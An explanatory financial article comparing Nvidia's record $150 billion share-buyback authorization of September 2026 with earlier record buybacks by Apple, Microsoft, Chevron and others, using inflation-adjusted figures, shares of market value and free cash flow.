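# Nvidia's $150 billion share buyback increase compared with earlier record buybacks

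## What a buyback authorization is and what Nvidia's board approved

Nvidia is an American company that designs the leading chips for artificial intelligence. On 28 September 2026, it announced that its board had added $150 billion to the amount it may spend buying back its own shares. This was the largest increase any company had ever announced, ahead of the $110 billion that Apple's board approved in 2024. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue came from its data center business, which sells AI chips and the systems that house and connect them.

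A share buyback, or repurchase, is a company's purchase of its own shares. A buyback authorization is the board's permission to spend up to a stated sum on those purchases. Some coverage of Nvidia's announcement confused the two.

### How a buyback works

Suppose a firm has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, so its earnings per share are $1.00. The shares trade at $20, so the firm's market value (share price times the number of shares outstanding) is $2,000. The firm spends $100 of its cash to buy 5 of its own shares and cancels them. The next year it earns $100 again, but with only 95 shares outstanding, earnings per share rise to about $1.05.

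The business itself is no better than before. It has the same customers and the same profit, and $100 less in the bank. If $2,000 was a fair price for the firm with that $100 inside it, then $1,900 is a fair price without it, and $1,900 over 95 shares is $20 a share again. Anyone who kept their shares now owns a slightly larger slice of a slightly smaller firm. (Even the $1.05 is a bit generous. If the $100 had been earning 4% interest, and that interest was part of the profit, next year's profit is $96 and earnings per share come to $1.01.)

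The price the firm pays does matter. Suppose the shares are really worth $20 but the firm buys at $25. Its $100 buys only 4 shares, and the remaining 96 are worth about $19.79 each, so the holders who sold have gained at the expense of those who stayed. At a price of $16, the same $100 buys 6.25 shares, and each remaining share is worth about $20.27. So a buyback makes the remaining holders richer if the managers would otherwise have wasted the cash, or if the firm buys below what its shares are worth, though nobody, including the managers, knows that value for certain.

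Many technology companies pay employees partly in shares, which raises the share count. If the small firm spends $100 to buy back 5 shares and issues 5 new ones to its staff, it still has 100 shares and still earns $1.00 on each. A large buyback can therefore leave the share count almost unchanged.

According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026), companies repurchase shares partly to return cash to investors and support the share price, and a buyback also signals leadership's confidence in the company's prospects. The return of cash follows from the arithmetic above, but the support and the signal depend on how investors react.

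### Dividends and the excise tax

The firm could have paid out the same $100 as a dividend of $1 a share. Each share would then be worth $19, and shareholders would have $1 in cash for each share they held. Before tax, shareholders as a group would be as well off as under a buyback at a fair price. But a dividend pays all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, while a buyback pays only those who choose to sell.

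Dividends and buybacks are also taxed differently. An American who holds shares in an ordinary taxable account generally owes tax on the whole dividend. Someone who sells shares in a buyback owes tax only on the gain over what they paid, and a shareholder who doesn't sell owes nothing yet. The difference matters less to a pension fund, which usually pays no tax on either.

Investors also expect a regular dividend to continue, and they tend to read a cut as bad news. They react much less when a company slows its buybacks for a quarter or a year, so buybacks are a convenient way to return cash that may not keep coming in. Nvidia uses both. In May 2026 it raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent a share to 25 cents (Nvidia, 2026). On roughly 24 billion shares, that costs about $6 billion a quarter, still much less than Nvidia spends on buybacks.

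Companies pay a tax on buybacks that they do not pay on dividends. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, publicly traded American companies have paid a 1% excise tax on their net repurchases since the start of 2023. Net repurchases are the market value of the shares a company bought back during the year minus the value of the shares it issued that year, including those it gave to employees. The small firm that bought $100 of shares would owe $1. If it also issued $60 of shares to staff, it would owe 40 cents. Nvidia would owe at most $1.5 billion on $150 billion of repurchases, and less if it issued shares in the same years. The tax is probably too small a share of the total to affect whether a company buys back stock.

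### Permission, balance and spending

Reporters and investors use the word "buyback" for at least four different sums. Suppose the small firm's board permits it to spend $300 on its own shares. That $300 is the authorization, and the firm doesn't have to spend any of it. The firm then spends $100, which leaves a remaining authorization of $200. A few months later the board approves an authorization increase of $150, which raises the remaining authorization to $350. A headline writer could now describe the buyback as $150, $350 or even $450 (everything the board has permitted so far), although shareholders have received only $100.

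In May 2026, Nvidia's board authorized another $80 billion of share purchases. *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes this authorization as an "$80 billion share buyback".

Nvidia's balance of unused authorization rose and fell through 2026, as the small firm's did. It was $58.5 billion when the financial year ended in January and $38.5 billion by late April. The board added the $80 billion in May, and about $99.0 billion was left at the end of July. The board added the $150 billion in September, and the balance was about $227.3 billion on 25 October.

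The $235 billion figure given with the September announcement is the amount Nvidia could still spend on buybacks that day. Subtracting the new $150 billion leaves $85 billion, about $14 billion less than at the end of July, because Nvidia had kept buying shares. The Associated Press wrote that the increase "brings its stock repurchase program to $235 billion", which could be mistaken for the size of the whole program since it began.

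Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter through share buybacks and dividends. Only the amount spent on buybacks counts against the authorization.

### Free cash flow and Nvidia's calendar

A board sets no money aside when it authorizes a buyback. According to KSL, Nvidia had $22.44 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of the July quarter, so the September increase was nearly seven times that amount. Cash equivalents are holdings a company can turn into cash almost immediately. The figure excludes longer-dated securities, which Nvidia could also sell. Unless it borrows, Nvidia will have to pay for much of the $235 billion with cash it has yet to earn.

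The usual measure of that cash is free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure (spending on buildings, equipment and similar long-lived assets). If the small firm's operations bring in $130 of cash and it spends $30 on machines, its free cash flow is $100. Profit can be much higher or lower than free cash flow, because accountants count a sale when the firm delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later, and spread the cost of a machine over the years of its use.

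Free cash flow does not subtract the money a company spends on stakes in other companies, because those purchases are not capital expenditure. This matters for Nvidia because a chipmaker that invests in its own customers may have less cash to return to shareholders than its free cash flow suggests.

Nvidia's calendar also needs a word of warning, because its financial years run almost a full year ahead of their names. The year ends on the last Sunday in January. Fiscal 2027 began in late January 2026 and ends on 31 January 2027, and fiscal 2028 ends on 30 January 2028. The "third quarter of fiscal 2027" is thus the quarter that ended in October 2026. A reader who takes "through fiscal 2028" to mean the end of calendar 2028 gives Nvidia eleven months too many. (Fiscal 2027 happens to have 53 weeks, so its last quarter is a week longer than the others, and totals for that quarter will look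 slightly better than they should.)

### The terms of the September increase

Nvidia's board added $150 billion to the company's buyback authorization, bringing the total it could spend to $235 billion. The new authorization has no expiry date. Nvidia expects to use the money through fiscal 2028, or over about sixteen months from the announcement, but did not give a schedule of purchases within that period.

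The authorization has no expiry date, and Nvidia expects to finish the buybacks in January 2028 but has not committed to doing so. If $100 billion is still unspent then, Nvidia will have broken no promise and can keep buying under the same authorization. The expected date does suggest that Nvidia plans to buy back shares faster than before. Spread evenly over the sixteen months, $235 billion comes to about $44 billion a quarter, roughly twice what Nvidia was spending on its shares that autumn.

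Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, gave the official reason for the authorization in a statement that the Associated Press published. He attributed Nvidia's growth to a once-in-a-generation shift to AI and accelerated computing (the use of specialized chips to speed up heavy calculation). Huang said Nvidia generates enough cash both to invest in the technologies behind that shift and to return capital to shareholders, and that the authorization "reflects our confidence in the long-term opportunity ahead".

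In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The authorization remained in effect because it was the board's decision, and Nvidia reported the increase again in the results it issued on 17 November under Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive.

Huang's statement explains why Nvidia thinks it can afford a large buyback, but it does little to explain why the board chose $150 billion or why it acted in September. Nvidia still had $85 billion of unused authorization, enough for about another year of buybacks at its recent pace. Huang also gave no calculation linking a cash forecast to the $150 billion.

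The increase may be so large partly because Nvidia is huge. It was larger than the entire market value of about 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as KSL reported from figures by the data firm LSEG. That comparison reflects Nvidia's size as well as the share of its value that the buyback represents. In the example above, the firm bought back 5% of its shares for $100. For a company worth $5 trillion, the same 5% costs $250 billion. When a few companies are worth trillions, they will set dollar records even if they pay out no larger a share of their value than companies did twenty years ago.

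How often a board votes also affects the record. A board that approves buybacks once a year has to approve more at a time than one that votes every quarter, even if both companies buy the same number of shares. Nvidia's board approved $230 billion in two steps within five months. If it had approved the full amount at once, the record would be $230 billion instead of $150 billion, although Nvidia could still spend the same total.

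Others explain the buybacks by considering what else Nvidia could do with the cash. Writing about the May increase, Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* (2026) reported a common Wall Street view that a company that sharply raises its payouts is tacitly admitting it is running out of profitable places to invest. Hoffman's *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback* (2026) took nearly the opposite view of the September increase, calling it a bet by Huang that Nvidia can fund large parts of the AI buildout and also reward its shareholders. Hoffman contrasts Nvidia with Alphabet, Google's parent company, which bought back $45 billion of its shares in 2025 but none in 2026 before Nvidia's announcement. The size of the authorization is consistent with either explanation, and also with the board simply thinking the shares were cheap.

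The $150 billion needs to be compared with Nvidia's earnings, market value and actual buybacks to see whether it is so large because the cash from AI chips is unprecedented, because the company is so large, or for some other reason.

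## Company announcements: the record authorizations side by side

Companies usually announce a buyback approval in a sentence or two of a press release, often with their quarterly results, as Apple (2024) did with the $110 billion authorization that Nvidia later exceeded. Those sentences give the limit the board set, and sometimes a date, but not how much the company earned or later bought.

Nvidia "touted" the increase as the largest ever, according to the Associated Press. Earlier announcements support the claim, at least in dollar terms. The table counts only the new amount each board approved, not the unused part of earlier authorizations.

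| Date | Company | New permission | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Microsoft | $30 billion | To use within four years |
| April 2013 | Apple | $50 billion | Raised the total from $10 billion to $60 billion, to use by the end of 2015 |
| May 2018 | Apple | $100 billion | No end date; followed a $210 billion program that was nearly used up |
| September 2021 | Microsoft | $60 billion | No end date |
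| October 2021 | Meta (then Facebook) | $50 billion | Added to the unused balance |
| April 2022 | Alphabet | $70 billion | Added to the unused balance |
| January 2023 | Chevron | $75 billion | No end date; replaced a $25 billion program |
| May 2024 | Apple | $110 billion | Added to the unused balance |
| May 2025 | Apple | $100 billion | Added to the unused balance |
| April 2026 | Apple | $100 billion | Added to the unused balance |
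| May 2026 | Nvidia | $80 billion | No end date; added to the unused balance |
| September 2026 | Nvidia | $150 billion | No end date; added to the unused balance, with use expected by January 2028 |

Some companies authorized the same amount more than once. Alphabet's board approved $70 billion again in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Microsoft's board approved another $60 billion and Meta's approved another $50 billion.

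Apple had held the record for thirteen years before Nvidia. It also described its 2013 increase as the largest in history, then beat it with $100 billion in 2018 and $110 billion in 2024. Apple's board votes every spring, and it approved $75 billion in 2019, $50 billion in 2020, and $90 billion in each of 2021 and 2022. Apple (2023) announced another $90 billion, and Apple (2025) and Apple (2026) announced $100 billion each. Since its first program in 2012, the board has authorized slightly more than $1 trillion of repurchases.

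The reasons companies give in these releases are not very informative. In May 2023 Luca Maestri, then Apple's finance chief, attributed the new $90 billion authorization to "confidence in Apple's future and the value we see in our stock". A year later he used the same words to explain the $110 billion authorization. Huang's remark about confidence in Nvidia's long-term opportunity is similar.

Apple's quarterly revenue was falling when it announced its record $110 billion authorization, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that day. When Nvidia set the next record, its revenue had just risen 106% in a year. Readers therefore can't infer how fast a company's business is growing from the size of an authorization alone.

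Apple is the most obvious company to take the record back, but it did not do so in the autumn. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026), a summary of the results Apple published on 2 November, lists a dividend and the year's repurchases but no new program. If Apple keeps to its usual calendar, its next vote will come in spring 2027. The other technology giants look less likely to challenge the record while they are spending heavily on data centers. Hoffman noted that Alphabet had stopped buying its own shares.

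### In inflation-adjusted dollars

Nvidia's $150 billion increase is still a record after adjusting for inflation, but the previous record becomes the $100 billion that Apple's board approved in 2018, not the $110 billion it approved in 2024. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between May 2018 and May 2024, so the 2018 approval was worth about $125 billion in 2024 money.

Nvidia's $150 billion increase is larger than Apple's $100 billion authorization of May 2018, even after adjusting for inflation. Prices rose by roughly a third between May 2018 and September 2026, so Apple's authorization would be worth about $133 billion in September 2026 dollars.

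Microsoft's 2004 announcement is harder to compare because the $30 billion buyback was less than half of it. Microsoft also announced a special dividend of $3 a share, worth about $32 billion, and doubled its regular dividend. It valued the whole plan at up to $75 billion over four years. Prices have risen by roughly three quarters since then, so in today's dollars the buyback would be about $53 billion and the whole plan about $130 billion. Nvidia's $150 billion increase is still larger than the whole plan, but the gap is much smaller than the one between $150 billion and $30 billion.

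Microsoft's $32 billion special dividend was a firmer commitment than any of the buyback authorizations in the table because it was a definite payment. Microsoft paid it to all its shareholders in December 2004, once the remaining formalities were complete. A ranking of buyback authorizations leaves that money out.

### As a share of the company

Inflation affects the comparison much less than the companies' growth does. Nvidia's $150 billion increase was about 2.7% of its market value, which was roughly $5.54 trillion at the time of the announcement. Apple's $110 billion authorization, announced on 2 May 2024, was about 4.1% of its market value of about $2.65 trillion, based on that day's closing price of $173.03 and about 15.33 billion shares outstanding. Relative to market value, Apple's authorization was about one and a half times as large as Nvidia's.

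The next table shows the same calculation for the earlier approvals. Each market value is the closing share price on the day multiplied by the number of shares then outstanding, rounded.

| Approval | New permission | Market value that day | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron, January 2023 | $75 billion | $346 billion | 22% |
| Apple, April 2013 | $50 billion | $381 billion | 13% |
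| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $831 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft, July 2004 | $30 billion | $308 billion | 10% |
| Meta, October 2021 | $50 billion | $915 billion | 5.5% |
| Alphabet, April 2022 | $70 billion | $1.57 trillion | 4.5% |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $2.65 trillion | 4.1% |
| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $5.54 trillion | 2.7% |
| Microsoft, September 2021 | $60 billion | $2.25 trillion | 2.7% |

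The largest approval in dollars is level with the smallest in the table as a share of market value. To match Apple's 2024 approval on this measure, Nvidia's board would have had to approve about $230 billion. To match Chevron's it would have needed about $1.2 trillion. (Plenty of smaller companies approve a tenth of their value or more without anyone outside their own industry noticing, so Chevron's 22% isn't a record of any kind.)

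This is fairly strong evidence that the $150 billion is a record because Nvidia is enormous, but weaker evidence that its board was being cautious. Market value reflects the profits investors expect over decades, while a buyback uses a year or two of cash. A company whose profits investors expect to grow quickly can therefore pay out all its cash and still return only a small percentage of its market value. Chevron, an oil company with modest growth prospects, will tend to look more generous than Nvidia on this measure whatever either board decides. Comparing buybacks with free cash flow avoids this problem but requires figures from the companies' accounts.

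The percentage also depends on the share price. Apple's 13% in April 2013 is high partly because its shares had fallen about 40% since the previous September. At the September peak, the same $50 billion would have been less than 8% of Apple's market value. Differences of a point or two in the table therefore probably don't mean much, but the gap between Nvidia and the authorizations at the top of the table is too wide to be explained by share-price changes.

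### Why announcements compare badly

The sums in the first table cover very different lengths of time. Microsoft gave itself four years to spend $30 billion but needed only two. Chevron set no end date, but a few weeks after its announcement it said it expected to buy $10 billion to $20 billion of shares a year. At that rate, $75 billion would last from just under four years to seven and a half. Spread over that time, Chevron's authorization falls from 22% of its market value to about 3% to 6% a year, much closer to the figures for the technology companies.

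The period a buyback announcement covers can begin before the announcement itself. In December 2022, Exxon Mobil said it would buy up to $50 billion of shares through 2024, but that total included about $15 billion for 2022, a year that was almost over.

Apple's approvals are closer to an annual budget. Its board expects to vote again in twelve months, so it has little reason to approve several years' worth at once. Nvidia's $235 billion, spread over its sixteen months, is about $176 billion a year, or 3.2% of the company's market value. Apple's 2024 approval, counted as a single year's, was 4.1%. Apple's is still larger relative to the company's value, but the gap is narrower than the headline sums imply.

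Nvidia's two approvals in 2026 totaled $230 billion, just over 4% of its market value, which is nearly the same share as Apple's single $110 billion approval in 2024. The fairest comparison depends on whether Nvidia's board approves more buybacks in 2027. If it doesn't, the $230 billion will have to last longer than Apple's $110 billion did, and comparing totals for a single year will overstate Nvidia's buybacks relative to Apple's.

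Companies also differ in what they count. Until 2017, Apple announced the total its board had authorized since 2012, including money already spent. In May 2017 it raised that total from $175 billion to $210 billion. The $210 billion in old headlines can't be compared directly with Nvidia's $150 billion increase, because only $35 billion of it was new. Nvidia's $235 billion includes no money already spent.

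Chevron's $75 billion authorization, by contrast, replaced its previous program. Any unused authorization lapsed when the new program took effect, so the net increase was somewhat less than $75 billion. Nvidia's increases are simpler to calculate because the company has added each recent approval to its unused balance.

### Nvidia's own sequence

Nvidia's large buyback approvals began only in August 2023, a few months after demand for AI chips took off. OpenCapital's data page *Share Repurchase Authorization Limit* lists the company's unused authorization at $7.24 billion for three quarters in a row in fiscal 2022, so Nvidia was using none of it then.

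The table compares each increase since then with Nvidia's market value and with the buyback authorization the company had left. The unused amounts are as of the end of the previous quarter, except the $85 billion for September 2026, which is as of the day of the increase. The last column divides the unused amount by the amount of authorization Nvidia used in its latest full quarter.

| Approved | Increase | Share of market value | Unused beforehand | Quarters it would have lasted |
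|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $25 billion | 2.1% | $4.0 billion | 1.2 |
| August 2024 | $50 billion | 1.6% | $7.5 billion | 1.1 |
| August 2025 | $60 billion | 1.4% | $14.7 billion | 1.5 |
| May 2026 | $80 billion | 1.5% | $38.5 billion | 1.9 |
| September 2026 | $150 billion | 2.7% | $85 billion | 4.4 |

The September increase was the largest of Nvidia's five authorizations, both in dollars and as a share of the company's value. MarketBeat put the May authorization at up to 1.5% of the company's stock. The five total $365 billion in just over three years. Apple's board authorized $310 billion over the same period, so Nvidia has overtaken Apple in total as well as in the size of a single authorization, but only because of the two approvals in 2026.

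The last column shows a clearer break with the past. In 2023 and 2024, the board acted when Nvidia had enough authorization left for about one more quarter of buybacks. Those votes were close to routine, because the buybacks would soon have had to stop without them. In September 2026, Nvidia had enough left for more than four quarters, so the board had no administrative need to act. That suggests the board meant either to speed up the purchases considerably or to impress investors, but an announcement alone doesn't show which.

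The increase looks more ordinary relative to Nvidia's own buying. The $25 billion approved in August 2023 and the $150 billion approved in September 2026 each equaled between seven and eight quarters of repurchases at the pace of the time. The board approved six times as much in 2026 because Nvidia was by then spending about six times as much on repurchases each quarter.

That pace is a rough guide because Nvidia's buying is uneven. The unused balance fell by only $3.7 billion between October 2025, when Nvidia (2025) reported $62.2 billion, and January 2026, then by $20 billion in the three months to April. At the slower quarter's pace, the authorization left before the May vote would have lasted more than two and a half years instead of six months. (OpenCapital's page omits the balance for the final quarter of each financial year, so it shows the whole fall from October to April as a single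 quarter's change.) The choice of quarter matters much less for the September vote, since Nvidia had used about $20 billion of its authorization in each of the two quarters before it.

### The largest remaining authorizations

The unused balance is a better basis for comparison than the latest increase, because it doesn't depend on how often a board votes or how a company words its announcement. Nvidia had about $227.3 billion left on 25 October 2026.

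Apple's annual report for fiscal 2024 put its unused buyback authorization at about $89 billion in September 2024. The board has approved another $200 billion since. Apple bought roughly $90 billion of shares in fiscal 2025 and, by Evans' figures, $86.4 billion in fiscal 2026. That leaves about $112 billion at the end of September 2026, or half of Nvidia's balance a month later. Even right after the April vote, Apple's balance must have been below $200 billion, so Nvidia's $235 billion was more than Apple had available at any point in the year.

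Microsoft had about $57 billion left of its $60 billion buyback program in June 2025, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's figure, although the two companies were broadly similar in size.

Apple's $112 billion would last about sixteen months at its fiscal 2026 rate of buying, which fits a board that votes every spring and prefers to keep a small reserve. Nvidia used about $21.7 billion of its authorization in the October quarter, and at that rate the remaining $227.3 billion would last more than two and a half years. But Nvidia expects to finish by the end of January 2028, five quarters after the October quarter ended. Unless it buys much faster, nearly $120 billion of the authorization would still be unused by then.

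## Financial accounts: the cash from AI chips against earlier technology leaders

Nvidia would have to spend roughly $45 billion a quarter on buybacks to use up its remaining authorization by the end of January 2028. Its accounts show how much cash the business brings in to pay for them.

### From revenue to profit

Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter was $115.844 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). About 93% of it came from data centers. Companies don't publish a separate cash flow for each product line, but that share is high enough that treating all of Nvidia's cash as cash from AI chips introduces little error.

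Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. Those direct costs were about $29 billion and went mostly to the companies that make its chips, supply the memory and assemble the racks. Operating expenses, mainly research and development, were another $9.2 billion, which left operating income of $77.5 billion. Tax accounts for most of the remaining drop to net income of $65.3 billion. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16% to 18% for the full year, according to the copy of its results in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). At that rate, the quarter's tax would be around $13 billion.

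Out of every $100 of sales, Nvidia spent about $25 on making its products and $8 on running the company, leaving $67 in operating income. It kept $56 after tax. Apple's operating income was about $32 for every $100 of sales in fiscal 2024, the year it authorized a $110 billion buyback.

Nvidia expects that margin to slip. Its outlook, reprinted by TechPowerUp, forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the January quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion and with operating expenses of about $11 billion. That implies operating income of roughly $82 billion, more than in the October quarter. But the January quarter has fourteen weeks, and operating income per week would be slightly lower than in the October quarter, even though revenue per week would be about 4% higher. Blackwood points to the cost of memory and the growing complexity of Nvidia's systems as new questions for investors.

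### Profits that brought in no cash

For the April quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported earnings of $2.39 a share under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, and $1.87 on its own "non-GAAP" measure, which leaves out items it considers separate from its main business. The 52-cent difference comes to $12.8 billion across 24.4 billion shares.

Investment gains explain the whole difference. Nvidia owns stakes in many other companies and recorded $15.9 billion of gains on them that quarter. After tax at about 18%, the rate Nvidia applied to its adjustments, those gains added about $13.0 billion to net income, or 53 cents a share. Small costs, mostly from acquisitions, offset one cent of that.

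Almost none of this was money Nvidia could spend on its own shares. It sold only $26 million of its stakes during the quarter, and the rest of the gain came from marking up the stakes it kept. Accounting rules generally require a company to revalue a private stake when the business it invested in sells similar shares at a new price. Nvidia's holdings of listed shares and unlisted securities grew from $35 billion in January to $94 billion in July. About $35 billion of the increase came from net purchases, and most of the rest came from higher valuations.

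The gap between the two measures shrank to 24 cents in the July quarter and 2 cents in the October quarter, so the October profit came almost entirely from Nvidia's sales. Older non-GAAP results are not directly comparable with current ones because, as Blackwood notes, Nvidia began counting stock-based pay as a cost in those figures in fiscal 2027.

### From profit to cash

Profit and cash flow can differ by tens of billions of dollars in a single quarter, even without investment gains. The table shows the steps from Nvidia's net income to its free cash flow in the two quarters before the board voted in September.

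| $ billion | April 2026 quarter | July 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Remove investment gains | −15.9 | −7.8 |
| Add back stock-based pay, depreciation and other non-cash items | +4.4 | +2.9 |
| Increase in unpaid customer bills | −2.2 | −22.3 |
| Increase in inventory | −4.4 | −5.8 |
| Increase in prepayments and other assets | −1.0 | −5.5 |
| Increase in what Nvidia itself owes | +11.2 | +2.9 |
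| Cash from operations | 50.3 | 24.1 |
| Capital expenditure | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Free cash flow | 48.6 | 21.3 |

Neither of these lines alone gives an accurate picture of the July quarter. Net income rose 2% from the previous quarter, while free cash flow fell 56%. Operating income, which neither line shows, rose 19%.

Most of the shortfall in cash came from unpaid customer bills. At the end of July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, up from $40.7 billion in April. That equals about 60 days of sales, up from about 45. The figure for October 2025 was 53 days, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's finance commentary.

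If customers had still owed 45 days' worth of sales in July, the amount they owed would have grown by only about $7 billion. The other $15 billion of the increase reflects later delivery or slower payment. A burst of shipments in the last weeks of the quarter would be harmless, because the cash would arrive in the next quarter. Longer credit for customers who are short of money would be worse news, but it would look the same in the accounts. This is worth watching because of the mix of customers. A machine-written summary of Nvidia's October filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), lists $60.1 billion of data center revenue from the very large cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from a group that includes newer AI cloud firms.

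Nvidia's inventory, the parts and products it has acquired but not yet sold, rose from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in July, roughly in line with the cost of what it was selling. Nvidia also pays some suppliers in advance to reserve capacity. These prepayments use cash immediately but reduce profit only when Nvidia sells the finished product.

Nvidia has also promised to buy far more than it has paid for. Its supply commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of the commentary. secwatch.observer puts them at $279 billion in July 2026 and $390 billion that October. At the October 2026 quarter's rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production costs. These commitments reduce free cash flow only as Nvidia pays for the supplies, so they will draw on the same future cash as the buyback.

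The timing of tax payments also shifts cash between quarters. Large American companies pay federal income tax in four installments a year. Because Nvidia's financial year ends in January, it owes no installment between February and April, and two between May and July. Nvidia therefore recorded a tax charge in the April quarter but paid most of it in the July quarter. The same thing happened a year earlier, when free cash flow fell from $26.1 billion to $13.5 billion between the same two quarters. Adding the two quarters together is fairer, and gives free cash flow of $69.9 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027.

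### A chip company without factories

Capital expenditure reduces these figures only slightly. Nvidia spent $2.7 billion on property, equipment and similar assets in the July quarter, less than 3% of its revenue. It designs chips and pays other companies to make them, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). An advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion or more, and TSMC spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, a third of its revenue.

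Nvidia's customers still pay for those factories in the end. TSMC recovers the expense in the price of each wafer (the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips), and Nvidia records that price as a production cost. But Nvidia doesn't have to put up the money years before it has anything to sell. If demand fell, TSMC would be left with the idle machines.

But the arrangement has become less one-sided as Nvidia has grown. Nvidia lists its reliance on outside manufacturers among its main business risks, and it now pays in advance and signs very large purchase commitments to secure supply. These partly serve the same purpose as a manufacturer's capital expenditure but appear under different headings. Nvidia's small capital expenditure therefore somewhat understates how much it must risk to grow.

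### Nvidia's free cash flow since fiscal 2023

The annual figures below come from Nvidia's filings and use the company's own definition, which also subtracts small installment payments on equipment.

| Period | Revenue | Net income | Free cash flow | Free cash flow as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.8 billion | 14% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $29.8 billion | $26.9 billion | 44% |
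| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $72.9 billion | $60.7 billion | 47% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $120.1 billion | $96.6 billion | 45% |
| April 2026 quarter | $81.6 billion | $58.3 billion | $48.6 billion | 59% |
| July 2026 quarter | $96.2 billion | $59.7 billion | $21.3 billion | 22% |

Free cash flow grew nearly 26-fold in three years. (Fiscal 2023 was a poor year for Nvidia, so it makes a flattering starting point. Measured from fiscal 2022, the increase is twelvefold over four years.)

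However, a shrinking share of Nvidia's profit has been arriving as cash. Free cash flow was 91% of net income in fiscal 2024, 80% in fiscal 2026 and 59% in the first half of fiscal 2027. Investment gains explain part of the latest fall, but without them the figure is about 70%. The rest of the fall is largely due to Nvidia's rapid growth, because it has to pay for parts before it can ship a system and then wait for the customer to pay.

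This works in reverse when growth stops. Customers pay their old bills and the company orders fewer parts, so free cash flow can hold up for a quarter or two after sales start to fall. Strong free cash flow therefore isn't an early sign of healthy demand. Nvidia's cash flow might not hold up even that long, since its supply commitments could oblige it to keep buying.

### Set against Apple and Microsoft

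The next table covers the years around the earlier large buybacks, Apple's strong fiscal 2022, and calendar 2025 for both companies. The Apple and Microsoft figures come from the companies' filings.

| Company and period | Free cash flow | In September 2026 dollars | Share of revenue | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fiscal 2004 | $13.5 billion | $24 billion | 37% | −9% |
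| Apple, fiscal 2013 | $45.5 billion | $65 billion | 27% | +7% |
| Apple, fiscal 2018 | $64.1 billion | $86 billion | 24% | +25% |
| Apple, fiscal 2022 | $111.4 billion | $130 billion | 28% | +20% |
| Apple, fiscal 2024 | $108.8 billion | $117 billion | 28% | +9% |
| Apple, calendar 2025 | $123 billion | $128 billion | 28% | +25% |
| Microsoft, calendar 2025 | $77 billion | $80 billion | 25% | +11% |
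| Nvidia, 12 months to July 2026 | $126.9 billion | $129 billion | 42% | +76% |

After inflation, Nvidia's free cash flow in the year to July 2026 was about level with Apple's in 2022 and 2025, and differences of a billion or two are within rounding error. Outside technology, the oil company Saudi Aramco had free cash flow of almost $150 billion in 2022. If Nvidia's board had followed Apple's buyback policy with a similar amount of cash, it would have approved a sum fairly close to the one Apple approved in 2024.

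Nvidia turns a larger share of its revenue into cash than earlier technology leaders did. It produced roughly as much cash as Apple on about $303 billion of sales, compared with Apple's $436 billion. Microsoft came closest in 2004, at 37%, for a similar reason. Its software cost very little to copy, and it needed few buildings or machines.

Microsoft's capital expenditure rose from about 3% of revenue in fiscal 2004 to about 27% in calendar 2025, mostly because of data centers. Some of that money buys Nvidia's chips, which reduces Microsoft's free cash flow as soon as it pays for them and increases Nvidia's. Part of the cash for Nvidia's buyback therefore comes from money that its largest customers might otherwise have returned to their own shareholders.

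Nvidia's free cash flow is most unusual for how fast it has grown. It was up by three quarters when the company announced its buyback increase. Apple's free cash flow grew from $9.0 billion in fiscal 2009 to $42.6 billion in fiscal 2012, as the iPhone spread around the world. That was less than a fivefold increase in three years, and it was extraordinary for a company of Apple's size. Apple was growing more slowly by the time it announced its large buyback authorizations. The 25% growth shown for 2025 somewhat overstates its pace, because Apple paid most of a €14 billion back-tax bill to Ireland late in 2024, which lowered the earlier figure. Microsoft's free cash flow was shrinking when it announced its 2004 plan.

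Fast growth makes the next year's cash flow harder to predict. Apple had a decade of steady iPhone sales behind it when it approved its $110 billion buyback. Nvidia has had cash flow at anything like its present scale for only about three years, and hasn't had a downturn in that time.

### Months of cash

Dividing each authorization by the company's free cash flow over the previous 12 months shows how many months of cash flow the board approved at once. The result doesn't depend on inflation or the share price. The table also gives each company's savings at the time (cash and marketable securities minus debt). Nvidia's savings figure excludes its shares in other companies.

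| Approval | New permission | Free cash flow, previous 12 months | Months of cash | Savings minus debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2004 | $30 billion | $13.5 billion | 27 | $61 billion |
| Apple, April 2013 | $50 billion | about $46 billion | 13 | $145 billion |
| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $54 billion | 22 | $145 billion |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $102 billion | 13 | $58 billion |
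| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $127 billion | 14 | $23 billion |

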